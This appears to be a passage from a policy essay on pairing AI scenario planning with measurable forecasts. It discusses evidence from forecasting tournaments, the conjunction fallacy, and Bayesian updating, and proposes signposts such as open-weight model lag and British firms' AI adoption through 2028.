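Business forecasters can run into similar trouble. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, describes experiments in which people predicted demand for products such as mobile phones. Seeing a scenario that contradicted their first view sometimes made them more confident in that view. One experiment, reported in *When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental*, compared people who saw only past sales with people who also read scenarios for the coming period. The scenarios made forecasts less accurate and led to worse decisions about how much to produce.

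Training can change this result. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned forecasters to 45 minutes of scenario training, 45 minutes of probability training, or neither. They used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a forecast and what happened, so lower scores are better. On a yes-or-no question, a 90 per cent forecast scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, while a 50 per cent forecast scores 0.5 either way.

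Among people who worked alone, forecasts made in the first week of a question scored an average of 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. Across the whole first year, scenario training beat no training, and probability training beat both. Scenario training may have helped because the course warned against incoherent stories and against probabilities that add up to more than 100 per cent, the error Tetlock's experts had made. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that less than an hour of training against common biases improved accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent in tournaments over four years.

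This suggests adding a short lesson in probability to an AI workshop before participants read the scenarios. The evidence that such a lesson improves accuracy is better than the evidence for the scenarios themselves.

### What nobody seems to have measured for AI

Nobody appears to have run comparable experiments with AI scenarios. We don't know whether the officials at the Dutch and Canadian workshops became more accurate, more confident or more willing to keep their options open, or how long any effect lasted. Supporters of related methods also rely on evidence from outside AI. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) cites research in which people who acted out a conflict predicted the real decisions much better than people who only imagined themselves in someone else's place. But those were ordinary conflicts whose outcomes the researchers already knew.

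A government could fill this gap cheaply. If 60 officials were due to attend a workshop, organisers could choose 30 at random to go first, then ask all 60 to divide 100 points among ten AI policies and to forecast 20 events whose outcomes will be known within a year. The other 30 would serve as a control group and attend afterwards, so the government would still get everyone's advice. With so few people, the test could detect only a fairly large effect, so several departments might need to pool their results.

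### The dispute over probabilities

GO-Science treats the likelihood of each scenario as outside its scope. The 2023 UK government paper warns that numerical forecasts depend on assumptions, can draw on too narrow a group of experts, and may leave out law, culture and public acceptance. When officials asked experts when AGI might first arrive, the answers ranged from 2025 to never. Clingendael says that AI's speed and wide effects make forecasting "impossible as well as detrimental".

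Both organisations have good reason to distrust a single number for 2030. But British officials did forecast in 2023 that it was "highly likely" that a few companies would build frontier models in the near future, and "almost certain" that open-source models would keep improving. If they used these phrases as British intelligence analysts do, the first means a probability of 80 to 90 per cent and the second at least 95. Printing the numbers would have been more useful, because readers could then check later how good the officials' judgement was.

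Forecasters reply that a government can't set a budget using scenarios that have no probabilities attached. Suppose a Dutch ministry could spend €10 million on a fallback system that would save €50 million if its American supplier cut it off before 2030. The fallback is worth buying if the chance of a cut-off is above 20 per cent. An official who refuses to estimate that chance still has to decide whether to buy the system, and either decision implies a view on whether the chance is above 20 per cent.

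The forecasters whom Mellers and colleagues studied did better than chance on questions about world politics, so prediction is not impossible. But those questions stayed open for an average of only 102 days, and forecasts made earlier were much less accurate. In the second year, untrained people working alone scored 0.26 in a question's last week and 0.46 in its first, where lower is better and always answering 50 per cent would have scored 0.5. Tournaments are therefore much stronger evidence that people can forecast AI some months ahead than that they can forecast it for 2030.

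The claim that forecasts do harm is less well supported. An official might treat a 60 per cent forecast as a certainty and stop preparing for anything else, but the experiment at the port suggests that an official could make the same mistake with a vivid scenario.

### Why detailed stories are less likely

Every detail a writer adds to a scenario makes it less likely, though it often makes the story more convincing. For example, one scenario might say that Chinese companies will stop publishing their best models by 2029. Another might add that they will stop because the Chinese government orders them to after a cyberattack on Shanghai. The second version can't be more probable than the first, since the companies might stop for some other reason. Yet many people judge such a version more probable because it supplies a cause, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

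Scenario sets built from several axes can cover only a small share of the possible outcomes. If five axes each have two equally likely ends and are independent, any one combination has a chance of 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 3 per cent. Five scenarios then have a combined chance of about 16 per cent, which leaves 84 per cent for combinations that nobody wrote up. A reader who had spent a day with the five scenarios could easily feel that one of them had to happen.

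The share is larger if the axes are linked. Suppose the first axis is equally likely to end up high or low, and each later axis has an 80 per cent chance of matching the one before it. The chance that all five end up high is then 0.5 × 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 20 per cent, and the chance that all five end up low is the same. Those two scenarios together would cover more of the future than five did without the links. A team can therefore improve its coverage by working out which outcomes tend to occur together, even if it never publishes a probability.

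GO-Science uses each scenario to stand for a range of similar futures and expects the real one to mix elements of several. This weakens the argument from arithmetic, but it also means that a plan that works in both Slow Burn and Take-Off might still fail in a mixture of the two, such as very capable AI that few firms use.

### Questions attached to scenarios

*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) proposes combining scenario planning with forecasting. Planners write scenarios to find out what could matter, then attach to each a set of short-term questions that forecasters can answer. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) describes the aim as avoiding surprise while helping leaders decide what to prepare for first.

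The questions have to be precise. Treasurers Roundtable (2021) describes a "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes, while "Will I fall in love?" does not. "Will open models catch up?" also fails, because people could disagree about what counts as catching up.

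A forecasting question narrow enough to settle may be too narrow to matter. CSET's *Future Indices* describes the American research centre's attempt to deal with this problem through a pilot project called Foretell. A crowd of forecasters answered specific questions related to broad scenarios about technology and security. An official may learn little from one answer but can learn a good deal from several that point the same way.

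Suppose an official considers only two scenarios, Open Frontier and Transformation Economy, and thinks them equally likely. She gives open-weight models a 60 per cent chance of nearly matching closed ones in 2028 if the world is heading for Open Frontier, and a 10 per cent chance if it is heading for Transformation Economy. If they do, the probability of Open Frontier rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86 per cent, and if they don't, it falls to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.9), or about 31 per cent. She should be careful about adding a second question on nearly the same subject, such as how many people download open models, because she would partly be counting the same evidence twice.

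Some of the method's promoters have a financial interest in it. Good Judgment, which recommends the article, also sells forecasts, training and a monitoring tool. The method's logic doesn't depend on buying any of these, but a department should ask for a supplier's past scores before paying for its forecasts.

### Five signposts for access and spread

The signposts below are suggestions based on GO-Science's descriptions of its 2026 scenarios. Their thresholds are matters of judgement, and a department should set its own before the results come in.

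| Signpost | Measure | Threshold | Scenario favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models almost draw level | Raschka's lag for the best open-weight model, averaged over every day of 2028 | Under 45 days | Open Frontier |
| Two suppliers dominate | Share of British firms' spending on AI models that goes to the two largest developers in 2028 | Over 75% | Transformation Economy |
| Allies have to wait | Median delay between American and British customers' access to the three newest leading American models, at the end of 2028 | 60 days or more | Take-Off |
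| Business use stalls | Share of British firms that use AI, in the official survey for late 2028 | Under 35% | Slow Burn |
| Use spreads under supervision | Share of British firms that use AI and have a person approve most of its work, late 2028 | Over 40% | Augmented Growth |

The first measure uses a yearly average because the lag varies so much between releases. Its threshold is demanding. If a new open-weight model appeared every 40 days and each was 25 days behind on release, the lag would range from 25 to 65 days and average 45. The actual lag at the end of 2026 was 93 days.

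Counting the firms that use AI wouldn't separate the scenarios well. GO-Science expects about half of British businesses to have adopted AI in Augmented Growth and most of them in both Transformation Economy and Take-Off. The last signpost therefore also covers whether people still approve the work, which is the main difference between Augmented Growth and the other two. Measuring this would need a new survey question, as would measuring the share of spending that goes to the two largest suppliers.

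The American restrictions of June 2026 show why the third measure should include models for vetted users and count the return of a suspended model as well as its first release. Some American organisations regained access to Claude Mythos 5 before foreign partners did, but a comparison limited to Claude Fable 5 would have shown no delay between British and American customers.

### Keeping the forecasts up to date

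A scenario workshop takes months to organise, and AI can change a lot in that time. According to *Polyscene* (2026), one of the main weaknesses of scenario planning is that the exercise is hard to repeat whenever conditions change. The paper proposes software that generates the scenarios automatically. Forecasts attached to existing scenarios are easier to update, because forecasters only have to answer the same questions again.

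The signposts run to the end of 2028. A department could test its forecasters before then by adding a version of each question that will be settled sooner, such as whether the best open-weight model's average lag in the first half of 2027 will be under 90 days. By July 2027 it could score everyone who answered and give more weight to the forecasts of those who did well.
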